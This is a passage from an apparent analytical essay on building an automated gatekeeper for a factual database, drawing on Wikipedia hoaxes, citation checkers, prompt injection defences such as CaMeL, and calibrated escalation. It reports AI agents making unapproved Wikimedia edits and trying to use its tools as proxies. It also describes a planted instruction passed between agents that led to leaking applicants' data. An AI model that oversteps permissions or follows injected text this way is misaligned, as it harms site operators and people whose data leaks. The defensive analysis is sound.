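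Single false facts are even harder to count, and Kumar and colleagues left them out because Wikipedia has no label for a false fact in an otherwise correct article. In the best-known example, from 2005, a Wikipedia article claimed for about four months that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations.

In 2008, the philosopher P. D. Magnus added small false statements to Wikipedia biographies of famous philosophers, so he knew how many errors there were to catch. Editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, and he then removed the rest. That is far below 90% in an hour, even though many people read these pages. The experiment was small and is now old, but it is a better guide than the hoax figures to whether editors would catch a false founding date.

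### Do the footnotes support the text?

Wikipedia asks editors to cite a source for anything that readers might doubt, but the software doesn't check whether the source contains the claim. In 2023 researchers led by a team at Meta built a program, SIDE, that ranks citations by how likely they are not to support the claims they're attached to. For the worst-ranked tenth, people preferred the source SIDE suggested to the existing one 70% of the time. This shows that a program can find weak citations, but not how many of Wikipedia's citations are weak.

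The clearest count concerns machine-written text and comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. It ran the new articles its participants had written since 2022 through a detector and examined the 178 flagged as AI-written. Only 7% cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds contained a plausible sentence that cited a real, relevant source that did not support it.

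Checking whether each source exists would therefore have caught few of these articles, but comparing each source with the sentence that cites it could have caught many more. The detector picked these articles, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to all of Wikipedia, most of which people wrote before chatbots existed.

### The invented Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia

For about ten years, a user called Zhemao wrote about medieval Russia on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. She created more than 200 articles, many about wars, nobles and places that she had partly or wholly invented. The articles were long, detailed and full of references to Russian books. One described a huge silver mine at Kashin, worked by tens of thousands of slaves.

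In 2022 a Chinese novelist who writes as Yifan came across the silver mine while looking for ideas for a book. He wanted to know more and asked Russian speakers to look at the sources. They found that the footnotes cited pages and editions that did not exist. After he published what he had learned, editors went through the rest of her work, deleted most of it and banned her.

Zhemao had told other editors she had studied history in Moscow. In an apology, she said she was a housewife without a university education who couldn't read Russian. She had begun by putting Russian articles through translation software and filling the gaps with her imagination, until she was inventing whole stories. She had also used several other accounts to make it look as if other people supported her.

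The filters and bots were built to catch vandalism, and Zhemao's articles contained none. Patrollers and watchers missed the hoaxes because hardly any of them could read the sources and the articles looked like excellent work. In the American study, the signs of a hoax were a new account and a subject with few connections to the rest of the encyclopedia, but Zhemao had years of edits and a large set of articles that linked to one another. Kumar and colleagues had concluded that a hoaxer can easily fake an article's content but not its relation to other articles. Zhemao took a decade to fake both, whereas a language model could now write 200 connected articles in an afternoon.

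One reader who cared about an obscure subject, and knew people who could look up the books she cited, exposed her. A model that reads Russian could have made the same check when she added the first footnote, if the books were online.

### Croatian Wikipedia

A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation report found that a group of administrators had effectively controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to promote a radical nationalist version of history. They played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia under Nazi protection in the Second World War. The article on Jasenovac, where the Ustasha murdered tens of thousands of people, presented it as a collection and labour camp.

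Administrators can block users, delete pages and protect articles from changes. The group used these powers against editors who disagreed, many of whom gave up or moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition. Some members of the group also used extra accounts to win votes. On a small wiki, a few people acting together can outvote the remaining editors.

Croatian newspapers covered the capture in 2013, within a couple of years of its start, and the education minister advised pupils not to use the site. But Wikipedia's language editions generally don't intervene in each other's affairs, and the administrators had driven out the local editors who could have removed them. Editors from other Wikipedia projects didn't ban the most prominent member of the group until 2020, seven years after the newspaper coverage.

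An operator that runs its own gatekeeper and also hears the appeals is in a similar position to that group, even if it has no bad intentions. If the model is biased on some subject, that bias will affect how it handles the submission, the complaint about the decision, and the next person's attempt to fix it.

### Machine-written text since 2023

Chatbots made it easy to produce long, properly formatted pages with references, the sort that succeed as hoaxes. In December 2023 a few editors of the English Wikipedia founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find such text and remove or repair it. One early find was a long article about an Ottoman fortress that never existed, which had stayed up for almost a year.

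At first, editors could delete chatbot-written articles only through the ordinary procedure, which usually means about a week of discussion, while a chatbot can write one in a minute. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an article at once if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the chatbot's output. These signs include a sentence meant for the chatbot's user, such as an offer to expand the article, and references that can't exist. The rule is deliberately narrow. It catches careless people, but anyone who reads the text once before posting it can avoid it.

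A Wikipedia guideline of March 2026 prohibits using language models to write or rewrite article content, except to copyedit one's own writing or to translate articles from other Wikipedias. Since nobody can reliably prove that a model wrote a given paragraph, the guideline tells editors not to punish people for their style alone and to check whether the text meets the rules on content. It therefore mostly gives editors grounds to remove text that somebody already finds suspicious.

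An older rule requires operators of programs that edit by themselves to disclose them and get the community's approval. Some operators ignore it. Gizmodo reports that after editors banned an AI agent, its operator, a man named Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to their attempts to stop the agent with a kill switch and find out who was running it. He admitted that he might have suggested the agent's later post about its experience, so the agent may have been less independent than it had appeared.

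### The OpenAI agents

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed a larger case. After reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other websites, the Foundation's staff searched their own records and found unapproved edits by agents they believe OpenAI operated. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where users practise and which ordinary readers don't see.

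A few edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors format citations. The tool fetches information from other websites, and the Foundation believes the agents meant to use it as a proxy, so that Wikimedia's servers would fetch outside data for them. The Foundation does not say that this worked. Agents also tried to use a note-taking service hosted by the Foundation as a proxy, but failed. They sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

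The Wikimedia Foundation said nobody had asked for permission: "None of those approvals were sought in these incidents", according to its statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

As far as the Foundation found, the agents put no false facts into articles, so the incident didn't test whether Wikipedia would have caught any. It does show that the approval rule stops only operators who choose to follow it. The Foundation complained about how much effort it took to find the edits and work out whose they were, and it warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale". Editors' defences rely heavily on convincing hoaxes taking a lot of time to write, as they used to.

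### What a model acting alone can copy

A public history is the easiest of Wikipedia's defenses to copy. Zhemao's list of contributions let editors who had found one false article find the other 200, and the Foundation could publish a list of the agents' edits because the wiki had stored them. A database can keep the same record cheaply, provided that later software doesn't rewrite it, which is what happened to Grokipedia's log.

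Errors are technically as easy to reverse on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but a Wikipedia reader who spots a wrong year can usually change it back at once, while a Grokipedia reader has to convince the model that accepted the error. Undoing an edit also doesn't correct the copies that other programs have already made.

Independent reviewers are much harder to replace. Suppose ClueBot NG misses 60% of vandalism and patrollers miss 20% of whatever reaches them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 12% gets past both. Running one model twice helps less, because a submission that fools it once will probably fool it again. People's mistakes can be related too. The editors who admired Zhemao's articles all relied on footnotes they couldn't read. But the articles had a great many readers, and eventually one of them didn't make the same mistake.

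ClueBot NG also has an easier task than an unattended gatekeeper. It acts only on the worst-looking edits and leaves the rest to people, so it can miss more than half of the vandalism and still be useful. A model that has to accept or reject every submission must also judge the difficult ones, and its error rate will include its mistakes on them.

Even the bot's most lenient rule depends on human patrollers. It lets a user repeat an edit that the bot has just reverted, which does little harm when a patroller may check the second attempt. If an unattended gatekeeper adopted the same rule, any forger could get the false date accepted by submitting it twice.

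## Which safeguards work without a person in the loop?

An unattended gatekeeper has no patrollers to back it up, so its operator has to put more of the checking into software. Ordinary programs suit part of this work because persuasive wording doesn't affect their results. For example, a program that looks up a book in a library catalogue gets the same result whatever the submitter's comment says.

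### Checking that a source exists

A program can catch some invented references without looking them up. A book's 13-digit ISBN ends in a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of 10. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Schindler describes a tool he wrote to repair broken ISBNs on Wikipedia. It also turned up chatbot-written text, because language models often get the check digit wrong. But a random number passes one time in ten, and a forger can easily calculate the right digit.

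The gatekeeper can then look up the identifier and compare the whole record with the reference. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a checker on 100 invented citations from papers accepted at a leading AI conference. Some had the real identifiers of unrelated papers, and others combined details from several real papers. If a reference has no identifier, the gatekeeper can check the journal itself. Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes a librarian who checked the journal issues for two of a medical paper's references and found different articles there. Of the paper's 14 references, 12 did not exist.

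Automatic checkers catch most invented references but also flag many real ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
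| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

An operator that rejected everything RefChecker flagged would turn away half of all real references. If 5% of references were invented, about nine in ten of the flagged ones would be real.

Some of these errors came from extracting references from PDFs, which a gatekeeper can avoid by giving submitters separate boxes for title, author and identifier. Gaps in the databases are harder to deal with. A checker can decline to decide when it finds no match, but in *HALLMARK* (2026) a tool that did this left 71% of valid biomedical references undecided. Even a fairly careful checker makes mistakes. A web search found 8 real references among 75 that the checker in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) had classed as invented.

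For facts that an official register holds, the operator can let through only data that comes from the register itself. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) enforces such a rule in code, so an AI agent can add a bibliography entry only if it came from DBLP, a computer science database. This prevents the agent from making up an entry, though it can still choose the wrong one.

For other facts, the gatekeeper can ask for the exact sentence that supports the change. A program then searches for that sentence in the visible text of the fetched page. This stops both the submitter and the model from inventing a quotation. A model still has to compare the sentence with the claim, since "here since 1987" might refer to the building.

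A forged page passes all these checks if it contains the right sentence. The gatekeeper can also look for traces older than the submission, such as a copy in a public web archive. The archived copy must already contain the submitted fact, such as a founding year of 1987, because a forger can buy an old website and put new text on it. This check suits founding years, since a company that opened in 1987 has had decades to leave traces, but it is useless for opening hours that changed yesterday. Many honest pages have no archived copy, so a missing copy should count against a source without deciding the case. A forger who publishes the page a year before submitting it will still pass.

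### Counting origins instead of pages

Suppose someone submits a change to a furniture company's founding year, from 1994 to 1987, with links to the company's history page, a local newspaper article and a trade directory. All three are real pages on different websites, and all give 1987. A rule that requires two sources would accept the change.

To count origins, the gatekeeper records where each page got the year and when the page first gave it.

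| Link | Basis the page gives for 1987 | First appearance of the year | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company history page | None | 2021, in an archived copy | The company |
| Trade directory | A note that members supply their own details | 2022 | The company |
| Newspaper article | None, but the wording matches the company's page | 2024 | The company |

All three pages trace back to one origin. Suppose, as before, that half of all submissions are right and that each independent source multiplies the odds by 10. Counting each page as a source gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the new date is right, or 99.9%, while counting only the origin gives 10 to 1, or 91%. If the company wants to seem older than it is, its claim might multiply the odds by only 3, which gives 75%.

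The gatekeeper then searches for evidence that the company doesn't control. Suppose the official register shows that the company registered in 1994. This doesn't settle the question, because the founders may have run the shop for seven years before registering. The gatekeeper keeps 1994 and asks the submitter for a source that doesn't depend on the company. If the submitter finds a 1987 newspaper notice announcing the opening, the gatekeeper has a second, independent source and can accept the change.

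Many pages don't explain where they got a date. The safest rule is to assume that such a page copied the earliest page that gives the same date, but this gives no credit to a reporter who checked the date without mentioning how. The rule also relies on each page's account of its sources. A forged article could cite a trade directory from 1987, so the gatekeeper has to look up the directory too. An interview with the founder shouldn't count as a separate origin from the company's website, even when a respected newspaper prints it.

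A database can help the next gatekeeper by publishing each value's origin next to it. If the trade directory had a field that read "supplied by the company", a program could count the entry correctly without a model interpreting the page.

### Keeping orders away from the decision

Telling a model to ignore instructions in web pages gives limited protection. *ROPE* (2026) tested a defence that repeats the operator's task after the untrusted text. On tasks with fully specified instructions, this lowered three models' average attack success rate only from 61.9% to 54.9%. Newer models are better at resisting standard attacks on their own. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 attacks without a defence, but one of them obeyed two when the untrusted text was labelled as untrusted. With so few attempts, that increase may be due to chance.

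A more reliable approach is to keep untrusted text away from whatever makes the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit what injected text can do. In one of them, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a second model chooses the actions without ever seeing that text.

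The part of the agent that decides still needs information from the pages. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reading model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list written in advance by the designer. None of these can hold a sentence, so an instruction can't get through. The design also limits how many values the reading model can return, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

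For a founding date, the reader might return four fields:

- whether the page gives a founding year
- the year
- the date of the page
- the basis for the claim, from a list such as "official record", "founder's account" and "none given"

A short program can then apply the operator's policy. If a page contains a hidden instruction to approve the change, the reader has no field in which to pass it on.

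*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on AI agents that use websites. Software hides the untrusted parts of each page, and the agent asks a separate reader about them. None of the attacks tested succeeded. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a working copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, agents failed at tasks that needed free text unless a user approved the text first, and an unattended gatekeeper has no user to do this.

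Nikolić and colleagues also had a model find the untrusted regions from a page's structure, with all the text removed. On three popular sites, it missed between 0% and 8.5% of the groups of such regions. A gatekeeper could use this to hide readers' comments under a newspaper article. The method assumes the site's owner is honest, so it doesn't protect against the submitter's own website.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, handles more varied tasks. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, before any model reads untrusted text. A second model extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block its use. In the paper's tests, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted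 for nearly all of the 12.9%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded.

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of tasks without attacks, the share completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL typically needed about 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent. The trade-off may be shrinking. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a newer design called Randori was nearly as secure as CaMeL with its policy checks on, and as useful as an agent with no defence.

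A gatekeeper would probably lose less than these agents did. They had to write a new program for each task without seeing the data, whereas a gatekeeper does the same job every time, so an engineer can write and test its program once. It is more likely to lose nuance, as when a page says that the founders sold chairs from a garage in 1987 and opened the shop in 1994, but the record has a field for only one year.

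The separation also has to hold at every step. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The agent that read the database treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent copied the text into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions and sent the email. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel stopped all the remaining attacks but lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points. A gatekeeper would be open to the same attack if one model's summary of a page went into the deciding model's prompt.

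### Why false facts still get through

These designs stop injected text from adding actions the operator didn't plan. But accepting a change is already one of a gatekeeper's planned actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows in a formal model that an injection against the two-model design can only make an answer wrong, and that the plan then uses the wrong answer.

Hidden text could get the reader to return the year 1987 and the basis "official record", and the policy program would accept both because they are valid values. A forged page doesn't need hidden text, because the reader can report its contents accurately and still pass on a false date. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false information from the attacks their design covers, and Qu and colleagues note that CaMeL doesn't protect an agent's judgement from misleading text either.

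Separation still limits the damage if the reader handles each page with no memory of the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a program that screens job applications, where a hidden instruction in one résumé can improve that applicant's score but can't lower anyone else's. Similarly, a page that tells the gatekeeper to distrust all other sources would not affect how it reads them. Nikolić and colleagues note that an attacker then needs to control a large share of the items to change a combined result, but a submitter who has chosen all three links may already control that share.

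Software can check some of the reader's answers. It can search the page for the year, and if the reader reports an official record, it can look for that record in the register.

### Opening links safely

The program that opens links needs its own limits, because agents may try to misuse it. The OpenAI agents, for example, apparently tried to use Wikipedia's citation tool as a proxy. The program should reach only public web addresses, and it shouldn't hold passwords or have permission to edit entries. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar limits to the part of an agent that handles untrusted data, giving it few tools and an empty memory at the start of each task.

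*L3M* (2026) gives the example of a software build in which one agent downloads public files and the later steps have no network access. A gatekeeper built this way would decide from a stored copy of each page. The submitter couldn't change the page between the check and the decision, and an auditor could later see what the model had read. Fetching the page again from a different network address, with a request that looks like an ordinary browser's, may also reveal a server that shows the gatekeeper text other visitors don't see.

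### Limiting repeated attempts

A weak check gets weaker when a submitter can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% over twenty attempts and 23% over five. To keep that chance below 10%, the operator could allow at most two attempts.

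The formula overstates the risk if the 5% means that one forgery in twenty always works and the rest never do. In that case, sending the same forgery twenty times still gives a 5% chance of success. An operator can get closer to this case by storing each verdict and reusing it whenever the same claim arrives with the same evidence. The submitter then can't exploit random variation in the model's answers by resubmitting the same forgery, and has to change it.

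A retry limit per account is easy to avoid by opening more accounts. A limit per entry is stronger, but a rival could lock out an honest submission by first sending two badly supported ones for the true date. It seems better to allow another try to anyone who brings evidence from a new origin. No retry limit helps against someone who doesn't care which entries are wrong. If they submitted one forgery for each of 1,000 entries and 5% were accepted, about 50 false values would enter the database.

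An account's history provides some evidence of whether its submissions are honest. In Kumar and colleagues' Wikipedia data, accounts less than an hour old created many of the successful hoaxes but very few genuine articles. Making new accounts wait an hour would have delayed few honest authors, but hoaxers could have waited too. An AI agent can also easily build up a good record by submitting hundreds of true corrections before a false one.

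When an agent refuses a submission, it should explain what is missing to an honest contributor without helping a forger improve the next attempt. A reason such as "The sources all depend on the company" does this fairly well. The score, the threshold and the detail that made a page look forged are more useful to a forger. The attack in Fact2Fiction exploited published reasons in this way, but honest contributors like Savage still need some explanation.

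### Do several models make fewer mistakes?

If three models each accept a forgery 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts it only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%.

Real models are closer to the second case than their different makers might suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, which is much like judging whether a page supports a claim. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth:

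effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of the sentences in the datasets, so a gatekeeper might be more accurate, but the correlation would still matter.

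*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

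None of these experiments involved deception. A forgery would probably increase the correlation, because every model would read the same forged page. Giving a veto to the most resistant model may therefore work better than a vote. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended no invented products, but two weaker models could have outvoted it. However, it also refused genuine OpenClaw software, so a veto might block legitimate data too.

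Models can also divide the work instead of voting on the same question. Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2025), in *The AI Committee*, had separate agents check a data point's relevance, rate its source and compare it with the source's text. A program with fixed rules then accepts or rejects the data point, and another agent tries to repair what the program rejects. They tested the system on 303 data points that an AI tool had collected about natural disasters, police misconduct and Covid-19 apps.

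| System | Precision | Completeness | Time per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee using GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 78.7% | 12 seconds |
| Committee using GPT-5 | 100% | 66.7% | 89 seconds |
| Single agent using GPT-5 | 89.5% | 58.9% | 76 seconds |

Precision is the share of accepted data points that were correct, and completeness is the share of all correct data points that the system ended up with. The best precision was 100% and the best completeness was 78.7%, but no single version of the system achieved both. Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2026) published a conference version of the paper in March under the same title, and its best figures are lower, at 97.3% precision and 73.3% completeness.

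The committee did better than a single agent, but the data it checked contained accidental errors and no forgeries. Its source check also relies on what the model learned in training about a website's reputation. A submitter can exploit this with a forged page on a respected site, which could pass both that check and the comparison with the text.

### After the gatekeeper accepts a change

Some forgeries will get through, so the operator also needs ways to limit how far they spread. One is to delay publication, though this achieves little unless a program or person checks the change in the meantime. A program can reopen the links and look for other submissions that rely on the same new website. A preprint server deleted Ibrahim and colleagues' fake papers after two weeks, so rechecking the links after three weeks would have exposed them. But a customer who wants to know whether a shop has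 closed can't wait three weeks, so the delay should depend on the field.

Another safeguard is to publish each change at once and label it as unreviewed. The label has to be part of the data, because a program that copies only the founding year won't copy a note on the web page. In an unattended database, nearly every change would carry the same label, so it would be more useful for the label to give the number of origins and the date of the decision. Programs that need reliable dates could then leave out recent changes with only one origin.

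For each decision, the log should keep the submission, the stored pages, the model and policy versions, and the verdict. Later software should only add to these records, not rewrite them as happened at Grokipedia. If a website turns out to be a forgery, the operator can find every change that relied on it and restore the old values in one step. This shouldn't require approval from the original model, which may accept the same evidence again. The operator also has to send the corrections to everyone who receives the data, and to restrict who can start a mass reversal. Otherwise, a false accusation against a reliable newspaper could remove thousands of true facts.

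To find out how many forgeries get through, the operator can submit its own. Software intercepts these tests after the verdict so that nothing false goes live. By the retry formula, if the gatekeeper accepts 5% of such forgeries, 59 tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one acceptance. If it accepts 0.5%, 598 tests are needed for the same chance. The operator should mix in true changes with weak but genuine sources to measure false rejections, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. The tests cover only the kinds of forgery that somebody thought to include.

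An alarm for stopped decisions is much simpler. Grok usually ruled within minutes, so a day without verdicts while submissions were waiting would have clearly signaled a failure. xAI could then have closed the form or told contributors about the halt. An alarm should also go off if the acceptance rate suddenly jumps, which may mean a model update has broken a check or somebody has found a forgery that works.

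### What the checks cost together

Each added check wrongly rejects some correct changes. If a submission must pass four independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of correct changes, the gatekeeper rejects about 19% of them (1 − 0.95⁴). The losses will fall mostly on small companies, old books and places with little online coverage, because a lack of records causes several checks to fail together.

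The operator can reject fewer true changes by choosing checks that suit each claim. A change to a shop's opening hours may need only confirmation from the owner's verified account, while a change to its founding year can wait for a search of registers and archives. Some true changes will still fail because the only proof is a paper document or the memory of somebody who was there.

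## Which decisions should go to a person?

A person can telephone the founder of a furniture company or ask a library to photograph a trade directory from 1987. Escalation, which means passing a decision from the model to a person, can therefore settle cases that automatic checks can't. But people are slow, as Foodnoms' backlog showed, so the operator has to choose the cases where a person would help most.

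### What can trigger escalation

An operator can decide in advance that a person must review any change where a mistake could hurt somebody, such as a change to a criminal accusation against a living person, a drug dose, an allergen or a hospital's emergency number. Changes that are hard to undo should also go to a person. If a gatekeeper wrongly merges the profiles of two researchers with the same name, somebody has to separate their papers one by one, and other databases may already have copied the merged record. Ordinary software can apply these rules by checking which field and entry a change affects, so a submitter can't get around them with persuasive text.

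The direction of a change also matters. Deleting a true peanut warning from a food entry is much more dangerous than adding a false one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes a test in which false values were planted in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Some values loosened a safety requirement and others tightened it, and neither kind succeeded more often. So an operator shouldn't expect a model to be more careful about the dangerous direction unless a rule enforces it.

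Other triggers depend on the evidence. The model may be unsure, all the sources may go back to a single origin, or a page may contain text that looks like an instruction to an AI. A single origin is too common to justify a review every time, since many small companies' founding dates come only from the companies themselves. It works better as a trigger when combined with a surprising change or a serious possible harm. An instruction on a page is a good reason for a person to look, but not for automatic rejection, since a rival may have planted it. The only trigger that comes after the decision is an appeal by somebody affected by it.

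### Why confidence alone fails

A model's uncertainty is a useful trigger when the evidence is thin. A forger removes that uncertainty by supplying the missing evidence.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models that were instructed to decline a question if the five passages they received didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four were irrelevant, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the wrong name planted in that passage and 3% were correct.

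Setiawan then compared each answer with the same model's answer from memory and had the model decline if the two conflicted. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. A second version, which used another model to look for contradictions, kept more of the correct answers but failed when the first model's memory and the planted passage contained the same mistake. That could easily happen with a laundered claim, which may have been in the training data for years. The model may also have no memory of an obscure founding date to use for comparison.

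False evidence can also make a model sound more certain when it is wrong. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and a smaller model false passages on 100 questions. By Yigit-Sert's own ratings, the models worded their wrong answers more assertively than the wrong answers they gave with genuine passages. In the building-rules experiment, planted passages lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3. The models tested were mostly small or older. A better model should notice more forgeries, but its confidence won't help catch the ones it misses.

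Escalating whatever a checker can't confirm has the opposite problem, because reviewers would spend most of their time on honest submissions. One defence in He's thesis compared each answer with the passages it cited. Systems that used it refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, but they lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy when there was no attack. In the main experiment, the checker never identified a contradiction, only answers it couldn't confirm.

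### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

An unreliable confidence score can still be useful if the operator measures how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this into a procedure with a guarantee. Its models judged which of two summaries or chatbot replies people would prefer, and could decline to judge.

The researchers usually began with 500 cases that people had already judged. They set a very strict confidence threshold, then counted the cases above it (n) and the model's disagreements with people among those cases (w). From these they calculated a cautious upper limit for the true error rate:

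R⁺ = the largest R for which P(w or fewer errors in n cases, if the error rate is R) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the calibration is misleading. The procedure then lowered the threshold step by step and stopped when the upper limit on the error rate rose above the target, α. For example, with α and δ both at 5%, a threshold that 200 cases pass is acceptable if four of the model's verdicts are wrong, but not if five are. Five errors in 200 is a rate of 2.5%, but a model with a true error rate of 5% would make five or fewer errors by chance about 6% of the time, which is more than δ allows.

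The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model agrees with people in at least 1 − α of the cases above the threshold. It doesn't cover the cases that the model escalates, and if the people who labelled the calibration cases accepted forgeries as genuine, a model that agrees with them will accept the same forgeries.

In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement and δ at 10%, a series of models from cheap to expensive decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Accepting any GPT-4 verdict with a stated probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42% of trials. The cases the models left undecided were also harder for people. In a chatbot test that collected several human opinions on each case, an average of 82% of people sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases the models decided. Reviewers therefore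 get the cases on which people, too, are less reliable.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the same idea to factual answers. A model judges an answer from memory, searches the web if it is unsure, and flags the case for a person if it is still unsure, though the study did not include the human review. With an error target of 20%, searching raised the share of cases one model could decide on one question set from 7% to 82%. But with a target of 5%, no model decided more than 21% of cases on any set, and several decided almost none. The judges were small models, so stronger ones would probably decide more.

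There is also a minimum share that any method has to pass on. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives it for a model that is wrong in a share μ of all cases, when the target α is lower than μ:

share passed on ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

People handle the fewest submissions when the model refers only the ones it would have gotten wrong. Even then, if a gatekeeper is wrong on 10% of submissions and the operator wants an error rate of 2% among those it decides, people must handle at least 8.2%, or 82 of every 1,000. The real number will be higher because no confidence score picks out only the errors.

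### Why the guarantee lapses when submitters adapt

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, though some differences matter little. Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from one group of chatbots and tested on another, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, when many of the pages had changed, and the error rates stayed below the targets.

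The guarantee did not hold under larger changes. When Kotte reused thresholds on datasets where the models' overall error rate was above the target, the models still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this.

A dishonest submitter creates such a change deliberately. Once they find a kind of forgery that the model accepts with high confidence, they can use it on hundreds of entries. The model could be wrong on all of them, whatever its error rate was during calibration.

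The guarantee can also hold while every attack succeeds, because it covers the average error. If 20 of 1,000 submissions are hostile and the model accepts all 20 but makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 2%, and an operator with a 2% target would see nothing wrong.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to cases where people know the model and change their behaviour to get the result they want, and *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers decisions that affect later data. A simpler approach is to watch for changes and recalibrate, as *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests. For a gatekeeper, this means people must keep checking a random sample of its decisions, including the confident ones. A small sample is slow to reveal a rare attack. If two of the 1,000 changes published each day are forgeries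 and people check ten a day at random, they will see a forgery about once every 50 days.

### Ranking the queue at Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people review every edit suggested by users without editing rights. An edit usually needs two approvals. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) examined 3,888,805 of these edits from 2011 to May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84.33%, so most of their work went into edits they let through.

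To find out how much of this work a program could save, the researchers trained a model to predict rejection from 35 features of each edit, such as its size and the editor's record. They tested it on 20,236 later edits. An operator would send the edits with the highest predicted risk to people and could eventually publish the rest without review. The last column below assumes that reviewers would reject 15.67% of all edits, as in the full dataset.

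| Edits that people review | Rejected edits among them | Edits missed per 1,000 that reviewers would have rejected |
|---|---|---|
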